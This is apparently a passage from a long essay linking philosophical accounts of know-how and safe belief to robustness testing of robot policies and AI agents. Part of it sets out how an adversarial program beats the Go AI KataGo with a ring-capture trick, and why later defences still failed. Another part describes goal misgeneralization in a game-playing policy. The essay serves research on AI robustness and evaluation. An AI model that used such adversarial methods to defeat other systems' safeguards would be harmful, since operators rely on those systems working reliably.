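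Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the principle. He thinks that when we don't know which action will turn out best, all we can reasonably do is weigh the evidence and choose something with a good chance of success and few drawbacks. We do this all the time, and he wouldn't blame people who did so and turned out to be wrong. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* also disputes the claim that only knowledge can warrant acting on a belief.

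Hawthorne and Stanley have an answer to such cases. Suppose a driver at a fork has asked five people the way to a restaurant, and three said it was on the left. It is rational for her to turn left, although she doesn't know that the restaurant is there. She can act on her knowledge that most of them said left and that the restaurant is therefore more likely to be there.

This answer brings the two sides close to agreement on beliefs about methods. On Pavese's reading, believing that something is a way to reach a goal includes believing that it is sufficiently likely to succeed. Emil can know that his climb succeeds on 30 days in 100 and act on that knowledge without knowing whether he will reach the top. He and Schwarz would then agree about what he should do and differ only over whether he must *know* the figure or may simply go by his evidence.

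### How likely is likely enough

The view that probability and stakes suffice gives a simple rule. Suppose that a method succeeds with probability *p*. Compared with doing nothing, success gains the person *G* and failure loses her *L*. On average, then, she gains *pG* and loses (1 − *p*)*L* from each attempt. Trying is better than doing nothing if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L*, so she should act only if

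*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If hot water is worth £10 to the guest and a wrong attempt wastes £5 of her time, the threshold is one third. Either button has a 50% chance of being right, so it is worth pressing one. If a wrong attempt would burn out a part that costs £500 to replace, the threshold is 500/510, or about 98%. A guess would then lose her £245 on average, and even a belief that was 90% likely to be true would not be good enough to act on.

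The rule assumes that her only alternative is to do nothing. Often she can also check. Suppose she could phone the owner for £2 and learn for certain which button to press. She would then be £8 better off whatever happened. With £500 at risk, pressing without phoning is better only if she is more than 99.6% sure. This may be most of what Sarah means when she complains that Hannah didn't know where the restaurant was, since Hannah could easily have asked a passer-by.

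The same arithmetic explains one of Hawthorne and Stanley's main examples. Someone offers you a cent for a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. You reason that you will lose, so you might as well take the cent. Hawthorne and Stanley think this reasoning is absurd because you don't know that you will lose. But selling gains you one cent if the ticket loses and costs you $4,999.99 if it wins. The threshold is 99.9998%, and your chance of losing is only 99.99%, so selling is a bad bargain whether or not you know that you will lose.

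In another of their examples, the action is right and only the reasoning is wrong. A doctor performs a dangerous operation that is worth the risk, but he does so because he has concluded that the patient won't die. The rule permits the operation and doesn't cover his reasoning. The knowledge-action principle does add something here, because a doctor who ignores the risk may not have blood ready if the patient starts to bleed, even though he will make the same choice today as one who weighs it.

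Hawthorne and Stanley accept calculations of this kind but give everything a person knows a probability of 1. This creates a difficulty, because a probability of 1 exceeds the threshold however large the loss. If the guest knows on the second evening that the left button lights the boiler, she should apparently press it for a warm bath even if a mistake would kill her.

On one view, a person may lose knowledge when the stakes rise. Langford's *From SSI to contextualism* describes a problem that Baron Reed raised for this view. A very reliable stockbroker tells a client that a stock will rise, and he moves a quarter of his assets into it. She persuades him to move another quarter, then another. When she proposes moving everything, the stakes are so high that he no longer counts as knowing that the stock will rise. He therefore can't rely on that belief at all, so he sells what he has bought.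 The broker then calls and suggests a quarter again, taking a fee each time. Bob Beddor replies that the client is rational throughout because his evidence keeps changing, as it would if someone were wiping his memory. Langford answers that the client's reasons for his earlier investments are as good as ever, so he should keep those investments and decline the last one.

Langford seems to be right about what the client should do, and the threshold rule gives the same result without requiring any change in what the client knows. The probability that the stock will rise stays the same, but the threshold for risking everything is higher than the threshold for risking a quarter.

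Hawthorne and Stanley's other answer bears more directly on safety. They distinguish whether a person acted as she should from what her action shows about her. Someone who stakes her life on something she knows may be acting correctly, yet she would do the same in similar situations where she only seemed to know. If such situations could easily arise, her readiness to do so is a serious fault. The person who has memorised "left button, dial at zero" and would press it on any boiler has much the same fault.

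### Two methods that work nine times in ten

The threshold rule does not include safety as a separate condition. If two beliefs are equally probable and the stakes are the same, the rule treats them alike, even if only one of them could easily have been false. This seems correct for a single attempt, but the difference between the beliefs matters when a person uses a method repeatedly.

Suppose a gardener wants to graft 20 apple trees. She can choose between two methods:

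- **Method A** comes from a book that is 90% likely to be right about this variety. If the book is right, every graft will take, and if it is wrong, none will.
- **Method B** is one that growers have tested for years. Each graft has a 90% chance of taking, independently of the others.

Either way, her first graft has a 90% chance of taking, and she can expect an average of 18 successes. But the results look very different:

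| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 grafts take | 90% | 12% |
| At least 17 take | 90% | 87% |
| At least 16 take | 90% | 96% |
| None take | 10% | Practically never |
| Chance for the next graft after one success | 100% | 90% |
| Chance for the next graft after one failure | 0% | 90% |

An average of 18 isn't enough for her to choose between the methods. She should choose method A if she needs every tree, and method B if she can lose four trees but not the whole orchard.

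She may also be able to learn from her first graft. If she grafts one tree by method A and waits to see whether it takes, she will know whether the book is right. If the graft fails, she can use method B for the other 19. This plan gives her 19.7 successes on average, more than she would get by sticking to either method. One failure with method B would teach her almost nothing. But if she has to graft all 20 trees in one afternoon, weeks before any result is visible, she can't learn from the first one in time.

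It can be sensible to break the rule for single attempts when she can learn from the result. Suppose a success is worth £10 and a failure costs £500, so a 90% chance falls well short of the threshold. With method B, she loses £41 on average each time, or £820 over 20 attempts. With method A, she can stop at the first failure, so she has a 90% chance of gaining £200 and a 10% chance of losing £500. On average, she gains £130. Method A is worth trying if she has at least six attempts ahead. If a single failure would ruin her, neither method is attractive, but over 20 uses her chance of ruin is 10% with method A and 88% with method B.

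Safety helps to describe this contrast. The variety's biology fixes whether the book is right, so if the gardener's belief in method A is true, it is true in all the close cases, and so is her prediction that the next graft will take. Her belief that method B has a 90% chance of success is also safe. Her prediction that the next graft will take with method B is as probable beforehand as the one about method A, but it isn't safe even if it turns out to be true, because it is false in ten close cases out of 100.

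This doesn't mean she should look for safety when she chooses a method. Suppose method A works only with a certain rootstock, and the nursery decided which rootstock to send her by tossing a coin weighted nine to one. Her belief in the method could then easily have been false, at least if we count the other way the toss could have gone. But all her trees have the same rootstock, so the table doesn't change. What matters to her is that all the attempts succeed or fail together. Safety is often a sign of this, but she can ask directly whether they will.

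She also can't tell, before the first graft, whether her belief in method A is safe or false. She knows only that if it is true now, it will be true next time. That is still useful, because it means she can learn a lot from one trial.

### Changed circumstances and new evidence

The gardener's 90% for method A is very fragile, since one graft will turn it into 100% or zero. Brian Skyrms, who devised the case of the defective match, called a probability resilient if it would change little whatever we learned within a specified range of facts. The 90% for method B is highly resilient to the results of a few more grafts. A method can therefore be robust to changed circumstances even when new evidence could easily change our confidence in it.

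Nora's belief about the route to the hut, for example, is true in every close case in which she holds it. But suppose another walker tells her, just as she sets out, that nine of the ten sheets in the box are wrong. She has no other reason to trust hers, so she should now think it has a 10% chance of being correct and that she has a 9.5% chance of reaching the hut. If a night in the wrong valley would be dangerous, she should turn back, even though she is on the right path.

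This is why the other sheets matter in practice, though they seemed not to. They cannot make her route fail, but she may find out about them. Someone whose belief fails the globalized test would often have to give it up if she learned how she came by it. Meno's guide has the same weakness if he got his opinion from a man who was usually wrong about roads.

Confidence can also be resilient when the belief is unsafe. A commuter who has caught the 10:40 bus every night for ten years won't change her mind because one passenger remembers a different time, and she shouldn't. Yet if the company came within one vote of rescheduling the bus this morning, her belief could easily have been false. News of the vote would lower her confidence, so confidence is resilient only relative to a range of evidence.

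Hannes Leitgeb uses a related idea, stability, to say when a person should believe something outright. Roughly, its probability must stay above a threshold of at least one half, whatever she might learn that is compatible with it. Suppose she believes that ticket 407 will lose a lottery with 10,000 tickets. The probability is 99.99%, but it drops to one half if she learns that the winner is either 407 or 12. That information is compatible with 407's losing, so the belief isn't stable. Leitgeb's condition therefore explains why a very high probability may not be enough for belief. But if she distinguishes only two possibilities, that 407 wins and that it doesn't, nothing compatible with its losing can lower the probability, so the belief is stable. Stability therefore depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, much as safety depends on how we describe the basis of a belief.

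### Whether misleading evidence can destroy know-how

A defeater is evidence that takes away a person's knowledge. It may count directly against what she believes, or give her a reason to distrust the way she came to believe it. If know-how is knowledge about a method, defeaters should destroy it too. In *The Defeasibility of Knowledge-How*, Carter and Navarro use the case of Ana and the grenade factory to argue that defeaters don't destroy know-how.

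Besides the original story, in which Ana loses confidence, they give two further versions:

- Ana also learns that Juana, who is more experienced than either of them, makes grenades in María's way. Ana is stubborn and goes on believing in her own method, although she shouldn't.
- All the women make grenades correctly. A reliable radio station then reports that their army has lost a battle because of duds, which in fact came from a different factory.

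Carter and Navarro judge these versions the same way as the original, because Ana's grenades work as well as ever. They suggest that she has lost the knowledge *that* she knows how.

Pavese thinks that Ana has lost her know-how because she can no longer make grenades intentionally, but also explains why it is tempting to say that she still has it. Lois can intentionally kiss Superman without intentionally kissing Clark Kent, because she doesn't realise that they are the same man. Similarly, Ana still knows how to carry out a procedure that is in fact the one for making grenades, but she no longer knows how to make grenades. Her know-how matches her knowledge of the procedure, since she still knows the steps but no longer knows what they produce.

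Someone might compare Ana to an Olympic gymnast who has doubts during a competition but still knows how to do her routine. Pavese replies that the gymnast can perform the routine intentionally at other times, whereas Ana can't intentionally make a grenade anywhere until she regains her knowledge.

This is a good account of the Ana who has lost confidence. It is less convincing for the stubborn Ana, who would not be at a loss if someone asked her for a grenade and would gladly teach a newcomer. She has a plan, believes in it, and carries it out successfully. Pavese would have to say that because Ana ought to have doubts, she isn't making grenades intentionally. Pavese could instead say that Ana still knows, since some epistemologists, as she mentions, deny that evidence about how one formed a belief destroys knowledge so easily. But then Ana keeps both her knowledge and her know-how, so the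 case doesn't show that one can exist without the other.

Kearl (2023), in *Knowledge-how and the limits of defeat*, describes another reply open to intellectualists. Cath has proposed that knowing how involves believing in a *practical* way that a method works, which means being disposed to carry out its steps at the right time and to adjust when something goes wrong. Misleading evidence might leave most of these dispositions intact in Ana even if it took away her knowledge in other respects.

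Carter and Navarro hold that damage to the ability is what destroys know-how. A chef with arthritis can't cook her best dish, but she could if the pain subsided, so she still knows how. A chef with Alzheimer's disease would have to learn the dish again. In another of their examples, Laura, a stockbroker who did very well in the 1970s and 1980s, can't master computerised trading, so she no longer knows how to make money for her clients.

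Kearl thinks that only the *rational* loss of knowledge counts as defeat. Tia sees smoke and knows that there is a fire on the mountain. She then hears that runaway smoke machines have been filling the air, and sensibly gives up her belief. Tim also knows about the fire from seeing the smoke, but he bangs his head and forgets about it. Both lose their knowledge, but only Tia's loss is defeat. On this account, the chef with Alzheimer's disease is like Tim. Laura is not much like either of them, because the market has changed and what she used to believe about making money has become false, just as the guest's belief did when the owner replaced the boiler. A view that ties know-how to true belief can therefore explain Laura's case as well as Carter and Navarro's view can.

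Whoever is right about whether Ana knows how to make grenades, she has a separate reason to stop making them. Her belief about how to make them is true and could not easily have been false. But given what she has learned, she should think it no more than about 50% likely to be true, and a soldier who relies on a dud may lose far more than he would gain from a working grenade. Her grenades either all work or all fail, like the gardener's grafts by method A, so throwing one would show whether they work. In Carter and Navarro's story, however, the only place to throw one is a battlefield very far away.

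## Robustness of plans and learned policies

If Ana could throw one of her grenades in a dry field and it went off, she would learn that they work in dry fields, but not whether they still work after a month in a damp trench. People who plan a robot's movements or train it to perform a task also have to ask whether success in one test would carry over to slightly different conditions. Unlike Ana, they can change the conditions one at a time and count the failures.

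A plan, in its simplest form, is a fixed sequence of actions. It is robust across a set of starting situations if the same sequence reaches the goal from all of them. A policy is a rule, often learned by training, that maps what a system observes to what it does. It is robust if the same rule succeeds in every situation in a set, even if it produces different actions in each.

### One plan for every starting state

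In *A Logic of Knowing How*, Wang (2015) bases a formal logic on robust plans. The formula Kh(ψ, φ) means "the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ", where ψ is a condition that people usually leave unsaid. For example, someone who claims to know how to get from the airport to the centre of Taipei assumes that the buses or taxis are running.

The logic describes an agent's options with a map of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an action. The map represents what she knows about her actions and their effects, so an action whose result she cannot foresee has arrows to more than one state. Kh(ψ, φ) is true if there is a sequence of actions such that, from every state in which ψ holds:

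- she can carry out the sequence to the end, whatever the earlier steps turn out to do, and
- she always finishes in a state in which φ holds.

The order of "there is" and "every" matters. In one of Wang's examples, a symptom has two possible causes, each with its own treatment, and the wrong treatment may kill the patient. A doctor who knew the cause could cure him. But if she knows only the symptom, no single treatment is certain to work, so she doesn't know how to cure him. If S is the set of states in which ψ holds, the difference is:

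- One plan for every state: ∃ plan ∀s ∈ S (the plan works from s)
- Some plan for each state: ∀s ∈ S ∃ plan (the plan works from s)

Only the one-plan version is enough for knowing how. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) similarly distinguishes knowing that some strategy will achieve a goal from knowing of a particular strategy that it will. Fred, who guesses the code that prevents a nuclear explosion, knows that some code will work but doesn't know of any particular code that it will.

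A robust plan can make up for ignorance. Wang describes someone who knows that she is in a certain part of a building but not where in that part. Moving right and then up takes her to safety from anywhere in it, but moving up first fails from some places. So she knows how to reach safety without knowing where she is. Similarly, if the guest in the cottage knows that one of the two buttons lights the boiler and that pressing the wrong one does no harm, she can press the left button and then the right. On Wang's account, she therefore knows how to light the boiler on her first evening. But if pressing the wrong button locks the boiler for the night, no single sequence works whichever button is the right one, so on this account she doesn't know how to light it.

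This test differs from safety. The guest's belief about the left button is true in every close case, but her map still includes a state in which only the right button works, because she can't rule it out, and that state counts as much as any other. A map can also omit something that could easily happen, such as a draught that blows out the flame. Kh(ψ, φ) may then be true even though her success is fragile. Safety also depends on which situation is actual, whereas in Wang's logic Kh(ψ, φ) has the same truth value at every state on the map.

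Areces and others developed a later version of the logic that comes closer to globalized safety. It groups plans that the agent can't tell apart, and she knows how to reach the goal only if every plan in some group works. If Nora's ten route sheets form one group, she doesn't know how to get to the hut, because nine of them wouldn't get her there. If the correct sheet is in a group by itself, she does know how. The logic doesn't determine which description is right, so whoever draws up the groups has to decide.

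### When the next step depends on what happens

Wang requires a plan that never fails, which would deny know-how to almost everyone who acts in an uncertain world. Castro, D'Argenio and Fervari (2025), in *How Lucky Are You to Know Your Way?*, replace this with knowing how to reach a goal with at least a given probability. Like weak safety, this tolerates some failures, and it has a similar drawback. In Wang's logic, someone who knows how to get from A to B and from B to C also knows how to get from A to C. But if she has only a 0.9 probability of completing each stage, her probability of completing both may be only 0.81.

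In one of their examples, someone is trying to leave a burning building and raise the alarm. If she takes the ramp, she has a 50% chance of coming out where she can press a panic button, which always works. Otherwise she can use her phone, which fails one time in ten. The plan "ramp, then button" therefore succeeds 50% of the time, and "ramp, then phone" 45% of the time. If she waits to see where she comes out and then uses whatever is available, she succeeds 95% of the time.

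Letting the agent adapt to the situation also makes planning easier. Castro and colleagues prove that, for fixed plans with probabilities, no algorithm can always determine whether the agent knows how to reach her goal. When she can adapt, an algorithm can determine this in polynomial time.

"Take the ramp, then use whatever is available" is already a simple policy. Wang's doctor could also follow a policy, "give the treatment that matches the test result", if she had a test that revealed the cause. A policy can replace a different plan for each state with one rule for all of them, but only if the system can observe the difference between the states and responds to it.

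### Average success and the worst case

Engineers usually train a policy by adjusting it to increase its average reward in the situations it meets during training. The standard mathematical model is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a certain probability. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the standard model assumes that these probabilities are known exactly, whereas a robust model assumes only that they belong to an "uncertainty set". *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the value of a policy π in a robust model as

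*J*(π) = min over *P* in 𝒫 of E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …].

Here 𝒫 is the uncertainty set, *P* is one way the probabilities might be, *r*₀, *r*₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. *J*(π) is the average reward of policy π under the *P* in 𝒫 that is worst for it. The best robust policy is the one with the highest *J*(π).

Suppose policy A always succeeds on the training layout but always fails on one variant, while policy B succeeds 90% of the time on both. If the variant makes up a share *v* of cases, A succeeds in 1 − *v* of them and B in 0.9, so A has the better average when the variant makes up less than 10% of cases. The robust objective compares worst cases, where A scores 0 and B scores 0.9, so it ranks B higher however rare the variant is.

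B shows that equating the worst case with strong safety and the average with weak safety is too simple. It fails one time in ten on every layout, so the claim that it has a 90% chance of success holds on both layouts. Pavese thinks that means-end beliefs have this sort of content. The same claim about A is true on the training layout and false on the variant. If variants make up 5% of cases, A succeeds in 95% of all cases, so it passes a weak condition on *outcomes* that B fails, although only B's chance of success is robust.

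The worst case can also be uninformative. If the set includes a layout in which a shelf blocks the object completely, both policies score 0 on it, and the robust objective ranks them equally. One remedy is to compare the policies by regret, the difference between the best score any policy could achieve in a situation and the policy's own score. Both policies have zero regret on the blocked layout, because no policy could do better there. If a perfect score is possible on the first two layouts, A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 0.1.

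*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a newer introduction with the same title as the survey, interprets the uncertainty set as the probabilities that are plausible given past data. The set then contains what the designer can't rule out, like the states on the guest's map. Even if the friction in a robot's joints is fixed and could not easily have been different, the set has to include a range of values when nobody has measured it. A worst-case guarantee may protect against the designer's ignorance, real changes in the surroundings, or both.

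### Robot arms in altered scenes

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Many researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. Many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time on the original tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models that others had trained, changing one feature of the scene at a time. The table gives the success rates of four of the ten models.

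| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 25.3 |
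| Layout of the objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 34.3 |

The models π0 and π0-fast are a real example of policies A and B. π0 scores almost nine points higher than π0-fast on the original tasks, but about 50 points lower when the camera viewpoint is changed. If these were the only two conditions, π0 would have the better average as long as changed viewpoints made up less than about 15% of cases.

These figures mainly concern weak robustness, since they show the share of altered scenes in which a policy succeeds. For most of the models, that share is high when the background changes and low when the arm starts in a different pose. Changes can also reduce success more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. If two changes each cut success from 100% to 80% and their effects were independent, together they would cut it to 64%. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials with OpenVLA-OFT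 for each pair of changes and found that success was consistently lower than independence predicts.

The high scores for reworded instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the soup. So rewording made little difference partly because the instruction had little effect on the policy's behavior. A policy is safe from error about instructions only if it responds when their meaning changes.

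In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found more extreme failures. They point out that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by shifts in the objects' positions too small to see. When they moved the objects further, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% on a group of tasks with varied goals, and a newer model, π0.5, scored 38%. They also removed a bottle of salad dressing that the arm was supposed to pick up, and the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle had been. They conclude that the models had largely memorised movements. That is a reasonable explanation of the empty grasp, but π0.5 must have learned more than memorised movements, because it still succeeded in more than a third of its attempts with moved objects.

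Varied training helps make policies more robust. Fei and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 further demonstrations in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera viewpoint changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose changed. The new demonstrations contained the same kinds of change as the test, so the gains show that training can widen the range of situations a policy handles, but not that the policy will cope with kinds of change absent from its training.

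Newer models do better even without such demonstrations. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026), trained only on the original demonstrations, scored 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall. It succeeded 96.2% of the time with changed starting poses, where π0 had failed, but remained weak on changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports corresponding scores of 96.75% and 80.03% for another model, ABot-M0. The brittleness that Fei and colleagues found in 2025 can therefore be reduced, but both models still do clearly worse on LIBERO-Plus than on the original tasks.

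ABot-M0's 80.03% success rate doesn't show how reliable the model is in any one scene, which matters for safety, because the test ran each of its 10,030 altered scenes only once. The model might succeed every time in about 80% of the scenes and never in the rest, or it might have an 80% chance in every scene. The gardener's two grafting methods differed in the same way. One success shows that the model is reliable in a scene only if its result there would be the same every time.

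### An opponent that looks for failures

Random trials are also a poor way to find rare failures. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows LIBERO-PRO's official procedure, which runs 200 trials for each pairing of task group and type of change. A policy that fails 1.5% of the time would still pass all 200 trials in about one test out of 20. Strong safety allows no failures in close cases, so such a test can refute a claim of strong robustness but can't establish it.

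A more effective way to find failures is to train an opponent to cause them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They kept KataGo's network and the rules fixed and trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of games when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, it lost 72% of the time.

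The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones and to overlook that the whole ring is about to be captured. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

KataGo would pass almost any weak test based on games against ordinary opponents, because it nearly always beats them. But it fails a strong test if games against someone who plays like the adversary are close enough possibilities to count. How close they are may have changed over time, even though KataGo itself did not. Such games were presumably a remote possibility while KataGo's opponents were people and copies of itself. Once the adversary's strategy was public, any expert who wanted to win could use it.

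Later attempts to defend KataGo show how hard it is to remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each:

- **Practice on known positions.** KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But a new adversary won 91% of games against a December 2023 version with a different trick, and another beat a stronger version from May 2024 in 56% of games with a new form of the ring attack, even when KataGo searched heavily.
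- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo and then trained KataGo against the adversary. The final program lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had trained on. A new adversary, which needed less than 5% as much computing power to train, beat it 81% of the time at a moderate level of search.
- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design that processes the board in another way. It too lost to ring attacks.

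Human players find the new forms of the ring attack about as easy to answer as the original, so someone who understands one can deal with the others. KataGo's training on one form did not reliably carry over to the next. The new attacks are very close to those KataGo had learned to beat if closeness depends on what looks similar to us, but further away if it depends on what KataGo's network treats alike.

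### A skill in the service of the wrong goal

KataGo plays badly against an unfamiliar attack, but in an older experiment a program failed while keeping its skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then put the coin in random places and changed nothing else. The character still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin.

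Whether this policy is robust depends on which success we measure. It reaches the end of the level robustly, but it collects the coin robustly only while the coin is at the end. Similarly, smoking was a dependable way for Susie to annoy Joe only while she kept tapping on the packet. During training, reaching the end and collecting the coin always happened together, so a policy that looked for the coin earned no more reward on average than one that simply ran to the right.

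Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels made the program much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and the program learned to find it anywhere in a level. So a policy can become robust in situations far outside those it trained on if the training favors tracking the right thing, though KataGo's extra practice didn't have that effect.

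Varied levels can be so rare that they have little effect on training for average reward. If the coin is out of place in 1% of levels, a policy that ignores it loses at most 1% of the average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains a policy to minimize its largest regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible score, and lets an adversary choose levels where that regret is large. In a maze game where a mouse has to find cheese, this method taught the policy to look for the cheese even when only 1% of the original levels had it in an unusual place, because the adversary chose those levels more often. The adversary needs some levels of this kind to choose from, so a worst-case objective doesn't protect against a possibility that the designer has left out of the set of levels altogether.

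### The same task, run again

In all these tests, somebody changed something about the task, but programs based on large language models can fail even when the task stays the same, because their output is partly random. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines agents that operate a computer's ordinary software on a user's behalf. One of them, Agent S3, ran on GPT-5, which is no longer among the newest models, and attempted each task ten times. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time.

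The 78% figure shows only that success was possible. The 36% figure is closer to a test of strong robustness because it requires success in every run, but ten runs are too few to establish it. An agent with a 95% chance of completing a task will complete it ten times in a row about 60% of the time, so it may look perfectly reliable. Not every failure reflects on the agent's ability, because some of the instructions were ambiguous.

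Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measures meant to be independent of how often an agent succeeds. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, find the share of successes, *p*, and score the task (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. To measure robustness, they change something that should make no difference. They might reword "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan", change the format of dates, or make a tool the agent relies on return an error. They then divide the agent's success rate after the change by its rate before, capping the result at 1.

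A study of 15 models on two sets of tasks found that models released over 24 months had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable. The study covered ordinary variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks like those on KataGo, so its results bear on weak robustness. Its overall score excludes the severity of failures, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

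Their robustness measure can miss failures that matter for safety. Suppose an agent completes 60 out of 100 tasks as originally worded and 60 after rewording, but only 40 tasks are in both groups. The two rates are equal, so its robustness score is 1, yet the agent failed 20 of the tasks it had originally completed when they were slightly reworded. Safety is a condition on each individual success, so a measure closer to safety would count how many of the originally completed tasks the agent still completes after rewording.

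### Which changes count as small

LIBERO-Plus reports that π0 succeeds about 70% of the time when the layout of the objects changes, while LIBERO-PRO reports that it never succeeds on one group of tasks when the objects' positions change. These results can both be right because the papers test different changes. In LIBERO-Plus, a changed layout may only mean extra clutter on the table, which several models handled fairly well, while LIBERO-PRO moves the objects the arm has to use. OpenVLA and π0 never succeed once an object has moved more than 0.2 units in the simulation, and π0.5 still sometimes succeeds up to about 0.4 units. All three would look much better in a test that moved objects no more than 0.1 units.

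Philosophers and researchers who train policies to withstand disturbances both have difficulty deciding which cases are close. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) notes that the researchers most often use a single type of set, which contains the cases within a fixed mathematical distance of the original. In the most familiar version, every number that the system observes may change by up to the same small amount. This version is easy to calculate with, but it can disagree with everyday judgments of similarity. If a cup moves a centimetre to the left, a few pixels in the camera image change a great deal, so the new image may fall outside the set. Yet the set can include an image with a faint pattern of noise that no camera would ever produce.

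Zhou and colleagues define their set more carefully. They limit the size of each type of change separately, and they exclude changes too small to make a real difference to the task. Leaving out the most similar cases suits a test meant to reveal memorisation, since a policy can pass those cases by repeating what it has learned. It would make no sense in a test of safety, which depends most on the closest cases. Zhou and colleagues also include tests in which the task itself changes. A policy that fails these may be inflexible, but that doesn't make its success at the original task more fragile, just as Nora's know-how doesn't depend on whether she could find a different hut.

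Fei and colleagues sort their altered scenes into five levels of difficulty according to how often four of the models succeeded in them. The levels are useful for comparing later models, but they can't explain why a scene is hard. Williamson's version of safety has the same kind of weakness, because he decides which cases are similar partly by judging whether someone knows.

Fei and colleagues call the changes in LIBERO-Plus modest, but some are quite large, such as moving the camera to as much as twice its original distance or swinging it round the scene by up to 75 degrees. A theorist who measures closeness by similarity would probably not count the largest of these changes as close. One who measures it by normality would want to know where people usually mount the camera, which differs between factories and homes. Tseng and colleagues use a third standard, the amount of computing power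 an adversary needs to find a way to win. A failure can be important by that standard even if it would hardly ever occur by chance, because an adversary can bring it about with little computing power.

Engineers, unlike philosophers, have to specify the set of perturbations before they run the test, so they can't save a claim of robustness by deciding afterwards that a failure was too remote to count. But they still have to choose perturbations that suit the robot's intended use. π0 succeeds only 15.8% of the time when the camera viewpoint changes, which hardly matters in a factory where the camera is bolted to the ceiling. Its 6.6% success rate from a new starting pose would matter a great deal if the arm began each job wherever it finished the last one.

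## Whether robust success requires a correct model of the world

A robot arm bolted to a factory bench can succeed by repeating the movements it learned there. If somebody moves the bench, tilts the camera and swaps the parts, repeating those movements is no longer enough. A robot that still succeeded after all these changes would seem to need something like true beliefs about what its movements bring about. Much as philosophers disagree about know-how, machine learning researchers disagree about whether a capable system needs a world model, meaning something inside it from which one could predict the results of its actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model and a system can keep looking at it.

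### Recovering causes from choices

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned what causes what in its surroundings if it decides well across a large enough range of changes to them. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. She can't experiment on them, so she can decide well from the first day only if she knows how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

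The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The surroundings consist of variables that influence one another, each with a finite number of values. The agent need not observe them all.
- The agent's decision affects how well things turn out, but not the variables themselves.
- No single policy is best whatever the surroundings are like.
- The agent learns which change has occurred, and decides well after any change to any variable, including changes that happen only with a certain probability.

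Richens and Everitt tell the agent about the change. They point out that this makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs for that task is also needed to cope with unknown changes.

If the agent always makes the best decision, its policy is enough to work out the whole causal network behind the outcome, including all the probabilities. The only exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects the spread of outcomes but not their average. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains intuitively that to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent has to allow for how the outcome's immediate causes affect it, then for the causes of those causes, and so on.

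The proof looks for the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to isolate a patient. Isolation is worth 4 points if the patient has a certain infection and costs 1 point if not. An observer wants to find out the infection rate *q* on her ward just by watching her decide. He tells her that a patient comes from her ward with probability *p*, and otherwise from a ward where nobody is infected. On average, isolating the patient then gains

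*p*[4*q* − (1 − *q*)] − (1 − *p*) = 5*pq* − 1.

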